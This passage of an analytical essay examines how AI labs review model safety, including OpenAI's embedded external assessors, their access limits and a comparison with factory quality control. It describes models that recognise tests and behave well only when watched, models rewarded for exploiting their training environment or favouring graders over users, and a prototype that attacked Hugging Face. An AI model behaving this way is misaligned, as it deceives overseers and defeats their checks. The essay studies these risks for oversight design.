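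Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI has secrets worth stealing, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. A company can also apply such a rule more strictly to people who annoy it.

The effect on everyone else depends less on what actually happened. A reviewer deciding whether to tell METR something awkward now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, at least by Korbak's account, involved communication with METR. That reviewer is safest saying less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing exactly what employees may tell an outside evaluator. American nuclear plants don't have to decide this themselves, because federal rules already protect workers who go to the regulator.

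OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose that the company make a safety incident public. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This process could expose faults that managers would rather not discuss, but it leaves the decision with the company's own leaders, and the policy protects the report more clearly than the employee who made it.

OpenAI's reviewers are weak on the fourth test because their promotions, shares and continued work depend on the company. After the one public dispute, the reviewers involved were no longer at the company.

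### Outsiders inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor avoids much of this problem by having a different employer. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work.

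| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
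| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with records of earlier tests and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and desks.

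OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, so if it found another prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face, the public would not learn of it from the report. But the Safety and Security Committee receives the full version, and Transluce can take a complaint to it directly. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, since it gives the directors a source of information that does not work for management.

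Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

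Critics objected mainly to these limits on talking to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. None of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

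The Hugging Face incident supports her view. The most important evidence was that people had seen the problem in May and carried on. An assessor who only studied the models would have missed this, but messages between colleagues might have revealed it.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Part of the caution is reasonable, because an outsider who could read every message would see trade secrets, personal matters and details of weaknesses in OpenAI's security.

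Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of all four choices, although he thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but said it did not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that it does not, and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The assessors still compare well with the auditors whom Gujarat's factories used to hire. Transluce is unpaid, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, only access and free use of the models. Neither would lose a fee by reporting bad news. But OpenAI chooses its assessors and could decline to invite them back, whereas a nuclear plant can't refuse its resident inspectors.

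METR also has a well-designed task, which is to look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Its misses should therefore overlap less with those of OpenAI's staff than if it repeated their tests. By the formula for joint misses, that makes a second check much more valuable. But the published terms don't give any of the four assessors the power to halt a run, so an assessor who finds something dangerous can only report it.

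### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did, and Altman made his pledge in response. On paper, Anthropic has set the higher standard. But OpenAI's September pledge was as broad as Anthropic's, and its November terms were much narrower, so the important comparison will be between the access each company's assessors actually get.

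In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation. Anthropic let outsiders report this, which suggests that it doesn't want only favourable reports. Inside the company, Anthropic does less well on the first test, because its 2024 policy leaves the judgement on safeguards to two executives who both have reasons to want the next model.

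The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. It also calls for this review for some large internal deployments, which OpenAI's staged reviews now cover too. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case is adequate. They are further from the model's developers than a reviewer on the research team would be, but they are part of the same company, and the framework gives no outsider a veto.

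### Where the factory comparison breaks down

Shewhart's control chart depends on a long series of similar products. AI companies make a few large models a year, and each can do things the last could not. OpenAI gives this as its reason for doubting that safety cases for AI can soon match those in aviation. A clean record with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next.

The problem is smaller within a single model. A training run produces thousands of recorded tasks a day, and a lab can chart how often monitors flag something, then look for a cause when the rate jumps. OpenAI does something like this before release, when it reviews alerts from staff use to see whether a model's behaviour has changed. Process control can work here much as it did in Shewhart's factory, but it will mostly find faults common enough to appear on a chart.

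The worst faults are probably rare. Ruling out a fault rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a fault. That would be hopeless for a shuttle, but it is possible for an AI model because a lab can run short tests automatically and in parallel. Testing for the kind of behaviour that appeared in July is much harder. That behaviour developed over days and involved many copies of the models working together, so running 300,000 trials of it would be expensive.

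Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes the risk that a model able to recognise tests could behave safely in them and differently once in use. OpenAI has found that, late in one kind of training, some models reasoned so elaborately about their situation that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

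Clean test results are much weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it can't distinguish tests from real work, there is only a 5 percent chance that 3,000 tests all come out clean, so a clean result is good evidence that the model is safer than that. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, it fails only one test in 10,000, and the chance of 3,000 clean results rises to 74 percent. The lab would need ten times as many tests for the same assurance, and it could calculate that number only if it knew how often the model recognises tests. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, running more tests does not help.

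A model that recognises safety tests is like a factory whose managers knew when the auditors were coming. Auditors got better evidence from unannounced visits and original records, and AI reviewers can similarly get it by monitoring the model's real work and examining how it reached its answers. A second team running the same tests would help little, because the model would recognise them whoever ran them.

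### What reviewers gain from working with developers

The same difficulties are a reason to start checking early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have often seen a model only shortly before its release. By then, Apollo says, a dangerous model may have been in use inside the company for months, and no test of the model alone will show whether the company's monitors cover all its work. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to be one of the evaluators who get access earlier. But the prototype is a strong example because it would never have had a final inspection.

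Developers also hold evidence that an inspector would struggle to find. OpenAI's technical report found that the company's training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, The Next Web reports. Deming would have called this a common cause, since it came from the system and could affect any model trained in it. Blocking one bad model would not have changed the rewards, so the people who design the training had to find and change them.

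Other faults grow during training. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint research that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what their grader seemed to reward over what users had asked for. A reviewer who follows the run can raise this while the developers can still alter the rewards. By the end of training, the reviewer can recommend repeating it or adding filters, both of which are costly. OpenAI's repairs after July show how expensive late correction can be, because the company had to rebuild its research systems around work already in progress.

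Greg Brockman is right that much of the safety work belongs next to development. But Apollo makes nearly the same case for early involvement, and it is an outside organisation with its own managers. Navy inspectors have worked on site at submarine yards for decades without reporting to the shipbuilder. A lab could likewise let its reviewers sit with the developers and see every run, but have them report to someone who isn't responsible for launching a model.

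The arrangement would have drawbacks. Developers may be more guarded with someone who reports elsewhere, and OpenAI's rules for Apollo suggest that a company soon starts restricting what an outsider hears. At present, OpenAI's own reviewers have much better access than protection, and the opposite is true, to a lesser degree, of its embedded assessors.

A lab can also measure how much its reviewers miss. METR has helped OpenAI stress-test its monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed to do so again. If a lab gave its own reviewers and outside assessors the same runs, some with planted faults, it could estimate how often both groups miss the same faults, as a factory can by having two technicians inspect the same parts.
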